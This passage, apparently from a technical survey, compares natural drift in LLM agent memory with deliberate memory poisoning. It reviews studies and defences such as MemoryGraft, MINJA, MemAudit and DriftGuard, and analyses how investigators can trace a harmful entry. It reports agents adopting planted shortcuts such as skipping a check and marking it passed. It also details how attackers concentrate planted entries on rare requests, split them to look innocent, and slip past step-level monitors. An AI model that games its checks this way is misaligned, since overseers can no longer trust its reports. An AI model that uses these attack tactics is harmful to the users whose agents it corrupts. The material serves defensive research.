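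GPT-5.2 had by far the largest fall, in tool use with ReasoningBank, a method that stores reusable reasoning strategies. This doesn't fit well with the idea of an agent trading safety for skill, because GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse at the tasks themselves with ReasoningBank than without memory (44.8% against 48.6%). The overall task score doesn't show whether performance was improving during the run, so it isn't enough to determine whether this case meets the formal definition.

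The scores also combine different qualities, so an agent can lose points for becoming easier to confuse even if it is no less careful about safety. Changes in a single quality differ between models too. During the mathematics stages with ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B's fairness score fell from 71.3% to 58.7%, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that unsafe shortcuts could eventually take over an agent's memory, but their experiments don't show this. Their method, TAME, stores a warning about possible risks with each lesson. GPT-5.2's score in tool use still fell with TAME, from 76.2% to 72.8%, but less than without the method.

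### What a distance measure misses

Lam and colleagues propose a drift measure, δ, that would in practice compare the embedding of an agent's memory with that of a log of raw observations. They reason that if each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites add at most T·ε. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that drift grows steadily.

The measure would miss several of the failures above. After the calendar changes, an instruction in memory to use "attendees" still matches the log of the earlier task, so δ is zero even though the agent gets the next task wrong. δ is also zero for an accurate record of an unsafe shortcut.

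Small changes in wording can also matter a lot even when they barely change the embedding. "Priority 1 is the highest" and "priority 4 is the highest" probably have similar embeddings, but an agent that confuses them will get every priority backwards. Dropping the owner's name from a login may hardly change the embedding either.

The measure can also give a false alarm. A general lesson differs from the raw records behind it as soon as a model writes it, so δ can rise while the memory becomes more useful. Claude Sonnet 5's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 40% to 58% with a memory it was free to revise, then began to fall.

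A more direct test is to compare an agent's results with and without its memory, as most of the experiments above do in some form. The test still needs tasks that bring up the faulty entry and a reliable way to check the outcome. Relying on the agent's own report would have missed nearly all the calendar and task-list failures, and AppWorld's official checks passed an agent that had paid with someone else's card.

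## What changes when someone chooses the errors

A planted entry and an accidental error can have identical wording, so poisoning and drift differ mostly in their pattern of errors. An attacker can choose which tasks the errors affect, when they arrive, how many there are and which way they push the agent, and can change tactics in response to defences. Nobody makes these choices in natural drift, but accidental errors can still follow a pattern.

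### The same ten errors in different places

Suppose that a memory holds 1,000 entries, 10 of them false, and that the system retrieves five entries for each task. If every entry is equally likely to come up, the chance that a task retrieves at least one false entry is

1 − (990/1000 × 989/999 × 988/998 × 987/997 × 986/996) ≈ 4.9%

Now suppose that an attacker aims all ten false entries at one kind of request, which makes up 1% of traffic, and that these entries outrank every other entry for it. False entries then fill all five slots whenever that request comes up and never appear otherwise, so the attack affects only 1% of tasks. Five false entries would be enough to do this.

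The agent retrieves an average of 0.05 false entries per task in both cases, but the attacker's are more concentrated. The table assumes the agent makes no mistakes of its own.

| | Scattered at random | Aimed at one request |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one false entry | 4.9% | 1% |
| Tasks where most retrieved entries are false | 0.0007% | 1% |
| Average accuracy if one false entry spoils a task | 95.1% | 99% |
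| Average accuracy if the agent follows the majority | Over 99.99% | 99% |
| Accuracy on the targeted request | Same as the average | 0% |

If a single false entry is enough to spoil a task, average accuracy is higher under attack than under natural drift. Someone who watched only the average would think the poisoned agent was healthier, even though it fails every time on one kind of request. If the agent instead follows the majority of the entries it retrieves, average accuracy is lower under attack. The two averages are equal when a lone false entry misleads the agent about one time in five. In the sleeper tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, agents used a retrieved false memory on 42% to 89% of related requests, so the assumption that one false entry is enough is probably closer to the truth.

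Only a well-aimed attack has the advantage shown in the table. A poorly aimed one can noticeably lower average accuracy, as MINJA did when it roughly halved a personal assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions.

Real drift is clustered too. When a calendar service renames a field, every stored record that uses the old name becomes wrong at once, and all of them concern calendar tasks. Copied mistakes also cluster around similar tasks. The random case in the left-hand column therefore makes drift look less harmful than it is, because about 98% of the affected tasks there have one false entry alongside four true ones, which gives the agent a fair chance of noticing a conflict. If all ten false entries concerned a tool that 1% of tasks need, drift would produce exactly the results in the right-hand column.

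An attacker can choose where the errors cluster. Accidental errors cluster where the world has changed or where the agent has repeated a mistake, whatever the stakes. An attacker can target a rare but valuable request, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, but then has to wait longer for it to come up. A request that makes up 1% of traffic has a 63% chance of appearing in the next 100 tasks, while one that makes up 0.1% has only about a 10% chance.

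### Random and malicious errors in learning theory

Computer scientists worked out a version of this contrast decades before there were LLM agents. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird studied a learner that tries to find a rule from labelled examples, where chance flips each label with probability η. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels it sees. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases disagrees with a larger share:

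η + ε(1 − 2η)

When η is below one half, the second term is positive, so the true rule has the fewest disagreements in the long run. In Angluin and Laird's bound, the number of examples the learner needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with no noise, that is about 1.6 times as many examples at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

Kearns and Li considered a much worse kind of error in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). With probability β, an adversary replaces an example with anything they like. For all but trivial problems, no learner can then guarantee an error rate below ε once β reaches

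ε/(1 + ε)

The proof uses a rare kind of case that makes up a share ε of real cases. Honest examples of it arrive at the rate (1 − β)ε. The adversary makes every replacement an example of this kind with the opposite label, so false examples arrive at the rate β. The two rates are equal when β = (1 − β)ε, which gives the formula above. The learner then sees both labels equally often and cannot tell which is honest.

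For a target error of 1%, the limit on malicious errors is about 0.99% of examples. Random errors in 40% of labels only slow the learner down, but malicious errors in fewer than 1% of examples can leave it guessing about an entire type of request. The attacker in the retrieval example used the same method, aiming every false entry at one request.

Agents are in one way more vulnerable than the theory suggests. The learner in these proofs can weigh every example it has seen, but the agent above sees only five entries. If five planted records of a rare request rank above fifty genuine ones, the agent sees none of the genuine ones.

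The result about random noise also doesn't show that agents can tolerate drift in nearly half of their memory. It applies only when each label flips at random, independently of the others, and with the same probability for every kind of case. Outdated records break this condition because they all go wrong together, and copied mistakes break it because one error causes the next. If only 5% of an agent's memory were false, but those entries were all it had about a particular tool, it would always be wrong about that tool.

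The theory is too pessimistic in another way. Kearns and Li's adversary may know everything, including the learner's method and the right answer, and can insert any example. An attacker who sends a single email knows far less, and the memory writer may drop or reword what they send. The language model may also use its prior knowledge to reject an absurd entry. Some entries, such as preferences and rules, have no correct label.

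### Ten records among 110

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) measured how much a few planted records can dominate retrieval. They attacked DataInterpreter, an agent that writes and runs code to analyse data and is part of the open-source MetaGPT framework. The agent used GPT-4o and kept records of past tasks to imitate in new ones.

The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes but contains code. When the agent reads the notes, it runs the code, which builds a memory store of 110 records. A hundred describe sensible ways to clean, check and report data. The other ten present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, as methods that have already worked. The attack needs no trigger phrase, because the agent is meant to retrieve the records whenever someone asks for similar work.

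The researchers then wrote 12 typical data analysis requests. For each one, the system took the three best matches by keyword and the three best by embedding, and merged the two lists. Of the 48 records it retrieved in all, 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9.1% of the store. Random retrieval would have returned about four planted records.

Merging two searches helps the attacker, because a planted record needs to rank high in only one of them. But part of the result comes from the design of the test. Srivastava and He wrote the planted records, the harmless records competing with them, and the requests. Several planted records covered the same subjects as the requests, such as checking a table's structure and anonymising data. The researchers acknowledge that their test set was small and handmade, and that their attacker knew which files the agent would read.

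The 47.9% also measures exposure, not harm. According to the paper, the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but the reported results count only retrieved records, so they don't show how often that happened. Some imitation is likely, because experience-following, which spreads accidental errors, should apply to planted records too. A system that stores only successful tasks can filter out many of the agent's own failures, but a planted record is harder to filter out because it arrives already labelled as a success.

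### A poisoned run and a clean one

Attack studies usually compare a poisoned agent with an unpoisoned one in the same state. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) also let the unpoisoned agents keep working to see how far they would drift on their own.

The test system used three agents to write a company report. The first retrieved the company's data rules, the second summarised what the rules required, and the third wrote the report. All three shared one document store with 90 genuine documents, and each query returned the three closest matches. After every session, the system wrote the agents' outputs back to the store.

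The attacker in this study can only upload documents. They upload one false compliance policy, which leads the agents to include information the real rules forbid in such reports, like a customer number or a patient's record number. The placement is the opposite of that in the worked example. The attacker needs the policy to reach all three agents, so it has to match three different kinds of query. No genuine document came up for more than one kind.

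For the test over many sessions, Ahad and colleagues combined 14 false policies with four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, which gave 56 pairs. They measured each pair at the start and after 5, 10 and 20 sessions. The clean-drift control ran over the same number of sessions with no planted document, so only the agents' own outputs accumulated. The score compares safety at session T with safety at the start:

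S(T) = (1 − v(T)) / (1 − v(0))

Here v is the share of queries that produced a forbidden identifier. A score of 1 means no change, and a lower score means the agents broke the rule more often.

| Session | With the planted policy | Clean-drift control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.185 | about 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |

Agents in the control also kept reading their own reports, but on average they did not deteriorate. The planted policy must therefore account for the fall, since reading their own reports was not enough to cause it.

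The paper also says that the attack degraded safety 5.6 times beyond benign accumulation, but its data don't support this. The number appears to be 1/0.179, where 0.179 is the poisoned run's score as a fraction of the clean run's. (Dividing the averages in the table gives about 0.169, and the paper attributes the difference to how it weighted the pairs.) That ratio compares how much safety each run kept, not how much each lost. The poisoned run lost about 81% of its starting safety, while the clean run gained about 14%. Because natural drift raised safety on average, the attack's damage can't be expressed as a multiple of it. The figures do support the claim that the clean agents ended up with between five and six times as much of their starting safety as the poisoned ones.

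The improving average for the clean pairs also hides some accidental drift. Violations were elevated in six of the 56 pairs, even though nothing had been planted. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to two of the models, which tended to produce patient identifiers when they worked on health records.

Other studies found that ordinary use makes agents less safe. Cheng and colleagues reported more declines than gains, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations increased as ordinary content accumulated in memory, although the test questions stayed the same. In that study, the content mattered more than its order, and memory systems that searched broadly were more likely to retrieve material from a past context that didn't fit the current one. So there is no standard rate of natural drift to measure an attack against, and each experiment needs its own clean run.

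The size of the poisoned run's fall is less certain than its cause. Ahad and colleagues chose the 14 policies partly because each had immediately raised the violation rate by at least 50 percentage points. The number of violations also depends heavily on how they are counted. The attack succeeded 19% of the time by a literal text search, but 88% when a judge model also looked for outputs that contained the identifier in other words.

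### Timing, number and direction

Much of the harm in Ahad and colleagues' study came immediately. In a single-session test of 65 false policies, a policy raised the violation rate by an average of 69 percentage points with one model and by 51 to 64 points with four others. It is unclear whether the starting level of the multi-session score already includes this effect. If it does, 0.193 understates the total harm. The first measurement after the start came at session 5, so the score also can't be used to tell how quickly the rest of the harm arrived.

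Drift through rewriting and copying usually takes longer, since each update or repeated task adds a little more error. But speed isn't a reliable way to tell an accident from an attack, because a correct entry can become outdated overnight when a company changes supplier, and a planted entry can have no effect for months.

A planted entry enters memory through a write, even if it takes effect much later. Natural drift can happen without any change to memory, because a stored fact can go out of date when the world changes.

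If an attacker plants several entries, their timing may also reveal the attack. *MemShield*, a proposed defence, looks for groups of entries that share a writer, arrive in a burst or come from overlapping contexts. Accidental errors are less likely to form such groups, although someone importing a folder of old documents could create one innocently.

Attackers face a trade-off in how many entries to plant. One document was enough in *The Misattribution Gap*. But according to *MemIncept*, isolated records that are strong enough to change behaviour tend to look malicious, while harmless-looking ones tend to have little effect. *MemIncept* instead uses a set of ordinary-looking queries that influence the agent only in combination. Gao and colleagues likewise found that checks made when records were written to memory let through records that did harm only when retrieved together. Spreading an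 attack over more entries makes each one less suspicious, but the attack then depends on the memory retrieving several at once, and the group may be easier to spot than a single entry.

Accidental errors can combine in the same way. Two accurate notes from different projects may mislead an agent that retrieves both. But when the errors are accidental, nobody has searched for the most damaging combination.

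Direction matters most for errors that build up in small steps. Suppose 100 updates each shift a stored claim by the same small amount, ε. If an attacker makes every shift in the same direction, the claim ends up 100ε from where it started. If the shifts go either way at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical distance is √100 × ε, or 10ε.

Natural drift is more harmful than the second figure suggests, because the models that rewrite memory have biases. Their summaries can make a tentative claim sound certain, and lessons tend to lose the conditions under which they apply. These errors go in the same direction each time and can add up almost as an attacker's would. But they reflect the model's habits, so they don't systematically favour one supplier or send money to one account.

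### Errors that respond to defences

Developers can stop an accidental error by removing its cause, but an attacker will look for another way in. In the study of shared logins, which involved no attack, naming each login's owner almost ended the misuse, but naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. A label that prevents honest confusion is therefore little protection against an attacker who can write the label.

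Memory systems that select and reword what they store have a similar weakness. This processing often broke up the entries planted by older trigger-based attacks, so Wang and colleagues designed an attack whose trigger survives rewording.

However, in tests by Yang and colleagues, text tuned against GPT-5.6-Luna usually worked much less well from memory on GPT-5.4-mini. A defender who changes the model or the memory system may undo much of the attacker's work, at least until the attacker tunes the text again.

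Drift can look adaptive even though no one directs it, because any filter removes the errors it can detect and leaves the rest. For example, an agent that keeps a lesson whenever the task succeeds will discard an obvious blunder but keep a shortcut that skips a safety check. After enough rounds, most of the remaining errors are ones the filter can't detect. This selection is slower and less precise than an attacker's search, but with both drift and poisoning, a low rate of detected errors isn't good evidence that the memory is clean.

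### Attacks that resemble drift

Researchers often use "drift" for the effects of an attack, which can be confusing. Srivastava and He say that their planted records cause behavioural drift, and Ahad and colleagues named their attack Semantic Norm Drift. *DriftGuard* (2026) presents a detector for "memory drift" but discusses the detector as a response to memory poisoning. In each case, "drift" means the agent's behaviour moving away from what it should be, whoever caused it.

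Some attacks imitate natural drift. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They studied chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. The colleague describes the results in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

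Some attacks also progressed unevenly, with the agent's behaviour looking worrying at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect. A monitor that raises an alarm only when behaviour gets steadily worse could miss such an attack. Because attacks can be irregular, an irregular path is not a reliable sign of natural drift either.

The article gives no detection rates and describes only attacked agents. It is therefore evidence that slow attacks can escape step-by-step checks, but not that they are indistinguishable from accidental drift. Testing that would require comparing attacked runs with clean ones. A Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), says the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access and points out that simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are.

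An attack known as OEP also makes poisoning harder to distinguish from natural drift. It plants experiences that are correct for the task they describe but don't transfer to other tasks. For instance, an agent might learn to skip a currency conversion from a case in which both amounts were in dollars. Checking the record against what happened would reveal nothing wrong, because the error appears only when the agent applies the lesson to an invoice in euros.

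Agents make this mistake even without an attacker, as when lessons about one household chore misled them on another. In OEP, an attacker deliberately supplies the experiences most likely to be misapplied. A single OEP record could be identical to a legitimate one, so any evidence of an attack would have to come from who supplied the record or from an unlikely concentration of similar cases.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent's own defence writes the harmful entry. The attack targets SED, which learns new security rules from attacks it has observed. The attacker causes a genuinely harmful event, and SED then generates and stores a rule that blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting availability failure, in which the system stops doing some of its legitimate work.

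The attacker never writes to SED's memory, the recorded event really happened, and the rule does what SED meant it to do. An investigator who looked only at the rule would probably see an overcautious lesson, which consolidation often produces without any attacker. It is still memory poisoning if the attacker staged the event to teach SED the wrong lesson. If someone had attacked for another reason and SED had overreacted in the same way, the stored rule would be the same, but nobody would have intended it.

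### What rewriting does to a planted entry

Consolidation damages accurate memories, and it sometimes damages planted ones too. Torres and colleagues saw only a few planted memories lost, all in the two memory systems that rewrite content before saving it.

Whether an entry survives rewriting depends mostly on its form. Rewriting often removes odd-looking triggers but usually keeps plain false claims. It is therefore a poor filter for lies that look like useful facts, which users are also least likely to question.

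Rewriting may also change how widely an entry applies. If a planted rule applies only to month-end reports and a summary drops that condition, the agent could follow the rule in every report. That would do more damage but also make the attack easier to notice, so the attacker might be worse off. If the summary instead reduces the rule to general advice to follow company policy, the attack stops working. Legitimate entries lose their conditions and details in the same ways.

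The loss of an entry's source is probably the more serious problem. In a scenario Ahad and colleagues describe, a system labels an uploaded document as external and treats it with caution. An agent then writes a summary that repeats the document's false claim, and the system stores the summary as internal because one of its own agents wrote it. The claim is no longer labelled external. Ahad and colleagues list this as a gap in their own defence and don't report how often it happens.

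A summary with a clean label does no harm until an agent relies on it. *Remembering More, Risking More* found that, in ordinary use, summarising creates risk only if the agent later retrieves and reuses the summary. The same is presumably true of planted material.

A direct test would plant true and false claims with known sources, run the same consolidation over many sessions, and count separately how many claims survive and how many are still attributed to the right source. Existing experiments mostly count survival. Their results suggest that rewriting removes some planted entries, especially those with unusual wording, but don't show how often rewriting makes a stranger's claim look like something the agent learned itself.

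## Finding out whether a false memory was planted

Suppose the travel assistant recommended Northline and the company lost money on the booking. To call this an attack, an investigator has to establish that the failure came from the assistant's memory and not from the language model, that a particular entry caused it, and that someone planted the entry deliberately. Changing the memory and running the agent again can often establish the first two but not the third, because deleting a false entry stops the harm whether it was planted or arose by mistake.

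### Memory or model

Ahad and colleagues tested how well an investigator could find the cause of a failure from logs alone. They took 64 failures they had caused with planted policy documents, so the correct answer was memory in every case. They analyzed these failures with three methods from Who&When, a 2025 study of how to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step.

| How the method reads the log | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
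|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By repeatedly halving it | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Only one of the three methods blamed the model for all 64 failures, though the paper's abstract says that the attribution system did. The paper also reports a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²², which is the chance of getting all 64 cases wrong if each had a 53.5% chance of being right. That figure was Who&When's accuracy on ordinary failures, but Who&When measured something different, so it isn't a natural baseline for choosing between memory and model.

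More seriously, the experiment included no failures caused by the model, so a method that blamed memory every time would have scored 100%. The results do show that these methods can mislead an investigator, who might then retrain the model and leave the planted document in place.

The agent's reasoning was a better clue to the planted document than its output was. In 59 of 65 attacks, the agent cited the document in its reasoning to justify including the forbidden identifier, so an investigator who had kept that reasoning would have known which document to check first. In the other six, the agent followed the document without mentioning it.

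Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that logs can't be used to distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, meaning here a model that training has inclined to break the rule. They compare an agent with a poisoned memory to one with a clean memory but a misaligned model. For the second agent, they replace the planted document with harmless filler that the system retrieves in the same places, and they assume that the model breaks the rule exactly as often as the poisoned agent does. They conclude that the two agents would produce identical logs.

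This argument has a gap because the logs, as the proof defines them, include the text each agent retrieved. One set therefore contains the false policy and the other contains filler. The proof treats the two as equivalent because the safety classifiers passed both, but a person reading the logs could see the difference. The theorem holds only for an auditor who doesn't have the retrieved text or who relies on the classifiers to judge it.

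*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) has a more careful version of the same idea. Suppose that two causes are equally likely beforehand, and that the probabilities they give to any possible set of observations differ by at most ε. Anyone who only observes will then pick the wrong cause at least this often:

(1 − ε)/2

If the two causes produce identical evidence, ε is 0 and the investigator can do no better than a coin toss. If ε is 0.2, the error rate is still at least 40%. The result concerns which part of memory caused a failure, but the same reasoning applies to whether memory or the model caused it.

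Both limits apply only to someone who just watches the agent. An investigator who can run it again with an empty memory can test the cause directly. A model that is inclined to break the rule should keep breaking it, while one that was following a planted policy should stop. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, may also help separate the cases. If the testers can't reproduce the failure when they run the model without its memory, they have evidence that the model alone didn't cause it. Ahad and colleagues' claim that red-teaming can't separate the cases therefore seems too strong.

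Emptying the memory is a crude test, since the agent may stop misbehaving only because it no longer has the information it needs to do the task. The memory and the model can also both contribute to the misbehavior, because the same planted entry affects some models much more than others.

### Removing entries one at a time

To find the responsible entry, an investigator can remove entries individually. Gao and colleagues stopped most corrupted answers this way, but they already knew which entries they had planted. Ahad and colleagues developed a search for cases where nobody knows. They call it Counterfactual Composition Testing, and it works as follows:

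1. Run the agents three times with the memory as it is. If fewer than two runs produce the harm, stop, because there is no stable failure to explain.
2. Sort the entries by how often the system retrieves them, with the most frequent first.
3. Remove the first entry and run the agents three more times. If the harm no longer occurs in at least two runs, report that entry as the cause.
4. Otherwise, put the entry back, remove the next one, and repeat.
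5. If no single removal stops the harm, report that the search found no cause.

The researchers tested this search on 25 attacks and 14 benign scenarios. One attack didn't reproduce its harm at step 1, so there was nothing to trace. The search found the planted entry in 21 of the other 24, or 87.5%. In the same scenarios, RAGForensics, an earlier tool that evaluates documents by their content, found none, because the planted documents read like ordinary policies.

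The three misses all involved gpt-oss-20b working on health records. It kept producing patient identifiers after the planted entry was gone, apparently because the agents' earlier reports had filled the memory with clinical vocabulary.

The method raised no false alarms in the 14 benign scenarios, but this is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A method with a true rate of 19% would still raise none in 14 scenarios about one time in twenty. The reported figures also come from the sixth round of testing. The researchers changed the procedure and some of the test cases between rounds, and two earlier rounds each had one false alarm. More importantly, the benign scenarios don't appear to have included honest mistakes that caused harm. When there is no harm, the search stops at step 1 and can't flag anything.

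Language models vary from run to run, which can also make the search identify the wrong entry. Suppose the harm occurs in 90% of runs. Removing an irrelevant entry doesn't change that rate, but there is still a 2.8% chance that at least two of the three new runs are harmless. If the search tests 20 irrelevant entries before it reaches the planted one, it has about a 43% chance of wrongly identifying one of them first. Sorting by retrieval frequency helped in this study because all three agents tended to retrieve the planted policy. An entry retrieved only for a rare request would be much further down the list.

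The number of runs is another limit, since a full search of 1,000 entries takes up to 3,003. The investigator can avoid most of these runs by testing only the entries that the system retrieved for the failed task, as long as the logs list them.

### When several entries act together

The search assumes that one entry is responsible. If memory contains two copies of a planted claim and either is enough to mislead the agent, removing one leaves the other in place. The harm continues, so the search clears both copies and reports no cause. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures in systems of several agents, describes the same problem for agents and events. It measures the effect of an element X as

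v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm | X removed)

When several memory entries are redundant causes, v is close to zero for each one, so the investigator has to remove them together. Redundant entries are probably common, since Yang and colleagues often found copies alongside the original.

In the opposite case, the harm requires two memories together, and the search can wrongly flag an accurate one. Suppose a planted rule says to treat the emergency provider as the default, and an accurate note says that Northline is the emergency provider. The assistant needs both to recommend Northline for every trip, so removing either one stops the harm. The search reports whichever the system retrieves more often, which could be the accurate note.

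Testing combinations of entries would solve both problems, but the number of runs grows quickly. A memory of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, which would take about 1.5 million runs at three runs each. The five entries retrieved for one task have only 31 combinations, or 93 runs. But whenever the investigator removes an entry, the system retrieves the next best match in its place, and that could be another copy. To be thorough, the investigator has to search the memory again after each removal and keep testing if new suspect entries appear.

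All of these methods also depend on the rerun resembling the original failure. Web pages change, and real payments shouldn't be sent twice, so an investigator usually has to simulate part of the original situation. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), earlier replay methods didn't report the evidence their conclusions required about how closely the replays matched the original runs. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, adds a useful control by comparing each change with a placebo change at the same step. For memory, the placebo could be removing an unrelated entry. If that stops the harm as often as removing the suspect entry does, the suspect entry probably isn't the cause.

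### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine removal with a second kind of evidence. Their method first takes each harmful event and each entry retrieved for it, removes the entry, and reruns the task. The entry's influence is

h(q, y) − h(q, y′)

Here q is the request, y is the original output, y′ is the output without the entry, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The method adds up each entry's influence across all the harmful events. It then uses a language model trained to recognise contradictions to find entries that contradict others on similar subjects. The final score is 60% influence and 40% contradiction, and the method deletes the highest-scoring entries.

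Tan and colleagues tested this on MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants records by asking questions. They ran one set of tests on multiple-choice questions, with 20% of the memory poisoned, and another in a simulated online shop, with 15% poisoned. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after deleting entries.

| Test and model | Before | Random deletion | Influence only | Contradiction only | Both |
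|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shop, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shop, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shop, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Neither signal was enough alone, but together they removed nearly all of the attack. The success rates of zero are probably optimistic, because they depend on the 60:40 weighting. When the researchers gave influence a weight of 40% or 80% instead, the attack still succeeded between 19% and 40% of the time after the clean-up. They compared the weights on the same tests, and an investigator facing a new attack wouldn't know which to use.

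MemAudit also stops working when much of the memory is poisoned. With 25% of the entries poisoned, the attack on the question tests still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the clean-up. In the shop, with 24% poisoned, it succeeded at least 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues say this happens because poisoned entries begin to support one another. Removing one changes little because others have the same effect, and none looks out of place among entries that agree with it.

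Natural drift can make the contradiction signal fail in the same way. If ten old notes name Northline as the provider and one new note names the company that replaced it, the new note is accurate but looks the most suspicious because it contradicts the other ten.

### DriftGuard

MemAudit works after someone has noticed the harm, whereas *DriftGuard* tries to predict, before the agent acts, which entries will cause harm. Its developers first ran many replays to create training data. At each step of a task, they restored the agent to its state just before it acted, then continued the task twice, once with the original memory and once with a single entry neutralised. A language model neutralised the entry by rewriting it, removing only the suspected harmful part. The developers ran this comparison three times for each entry and recorded by majority vote whether the change altered the agent's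 action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or rescued a failed task.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict these four results from what was known before the action. When the agent is in use, this model scores each retrieved entry without replays. The whole process, including rewriting the risky entries, adds about 1.5 seconds to a task, while direct replay takes roughly 20 times as long.

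The table shows how well it found harmful entries for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the harmless ones. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Benchmark | Harmful share of entries | Harmful entries found by *DriftGuard* | Found by Claude Opus 5, given examples | Share of *DriftGuard*'s flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 31% |
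| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% | 19% |

*DriftGuard* did better than a much larger general model, but most of its flags would still be wrong because harmful entries are rare. These errors matter less for protection than for investigation. In separate tests with three kinds of attack, attack success rates fell from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents also completed more of their tasks. The system rewrote any entry with a predicted risk above a threshold of 3% to 9%, depending on the benchmark. A 5% risk may justify rewriting an entry, but it is far too low to justify accusing someone of an attack.

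The training replays changed one entry at a time, so they too can miss the effect of entries that act together. The rewriting model must also correctly identify which part of an entry is harmful, although the developers discarded pairs in which the rewrite failed.

### The cause and the intent

MemAudit's influence score would be the same whether the Northline entry came from an attacker, a careless summary or an old contract, because removing the entry would have the same effect in each case. *DriftGuard* doesn't distinguish between these origins, since it counts both adversarial and misleading entries as drift.

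Ahad and colleagues and Tan and colleagues had planted every harmful entry they set out to find, so identifying the entry that caused the harm also identified the attack. In a real agent's memory, a harmful entry may not have been planted. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it beyond the conditions in which it was valid. A removal test would correctly identify such an entry as the cause, but it would not show whether someone had planted it.

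A proper test would put harmful honest mistakes and planted entries into the same memory, matched as closely as possible in wording and effect, and check whether the method can tell them apart. None of these three studies ran such a test.

### Evidence of intent

The most useful evidence is usually the entry's origin: who supplied the claim, when, and through which document or message. Models often lose track of where a claim came from, as Dash and colleagues explain, so the system has to record the source when it writes the entry.

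Even a recorded source may be false if the attacker could edit the memory store. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEMMARK* that verifying a suspect memory with labels stored inside it is circular. Their system hides a secret signal in the choices a memory system makes as it writes, such as which older note to link to. They recovered the full signal from the final memory without any outside logs, while using the wrong key gave results near chance. The signal identifies the system that wrote the memory, but it is not evidence of the motives of whoever supplied the content. An assistant's ordinary summary of an attacker's email would still carry a genuine signal.

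Knowing the source of a false memory doesn't establish whether it was planted either, since an outside web page may simply be out of date. The way the source presents the claim may be more informative. Text that a page hides from human readers but leaves visible to software is fairly strong evidence of planting, because someone making an honest statement to customers has little reason to hide it. An instruction to save the claim without telling the user is even stronger evidence.

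An investigator can also ask who benefits from the false memory. An entry that sends payments to a stranger's account is more suspicious than one that only wastes time. But accidental errors can benefit someone too. If the assistant confuses two suppliers, one of them gains, often the better-known one because its name comes up more. The evidence of planting is stronger if several unrelated errors favour the same party.

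Unusual patterns of retrieval may help as well. Ahad and colleagues measured how widely an entry comes up across different kinds of query:

W = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(qᵢ, qⱼ)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different queries that both retrieve the entry, n is the number of queries, and d is the cosine distance between two queries (1 minus their cosine similarity). The 18 planted documents they checked scored between 1.48 and 1.54, while eight genuine ones scored zero because none came up for more than one of the three queries. (With three queries, this formula can't give more than 1.5, so the reported scores are probably sums over pairs and not averages. The separation is the same either way.)

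This worked because the attack needed to reach three agents with different jobs. A genuine company-wide rule could be retrieved just as widely, and eight documents are too few to show how often that happens. Another attacker might want an entry that ranks first for one valuable request and never appears otherwise, but a legitimate note about a specialised task looks the same. Ahad and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could split a broad entry into several narrow ones. Retrieval patterns are therefore better for deciding what to examine first than for proving intent.

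Nearly identical memory entries are suspicious if they came separately from outside sources, because someone may have been trying to make a claim look established. Such entries can also be innocent, as when several colleagues forward the same outdated announcement. If the agent wrote the copies itself while reusing one original, they show only that the entry spread. Saved versions of the memory from before and after each session would help an investigator see which entry came first and whether later ones had a new source.

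### How rare planted entries are

Any test for intent also has to deal with how rare attacks are compared with mistakes. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 false entries is planted, and that a test catches 90% of planted entries but also flags 5% of honest errors. Out of 100,000 false entries, 100 are planted and 99,900 are honest. The test flags 90 of the planted ones and 4,995 of the honest ones. The share of flagged entries that are really planted is

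90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

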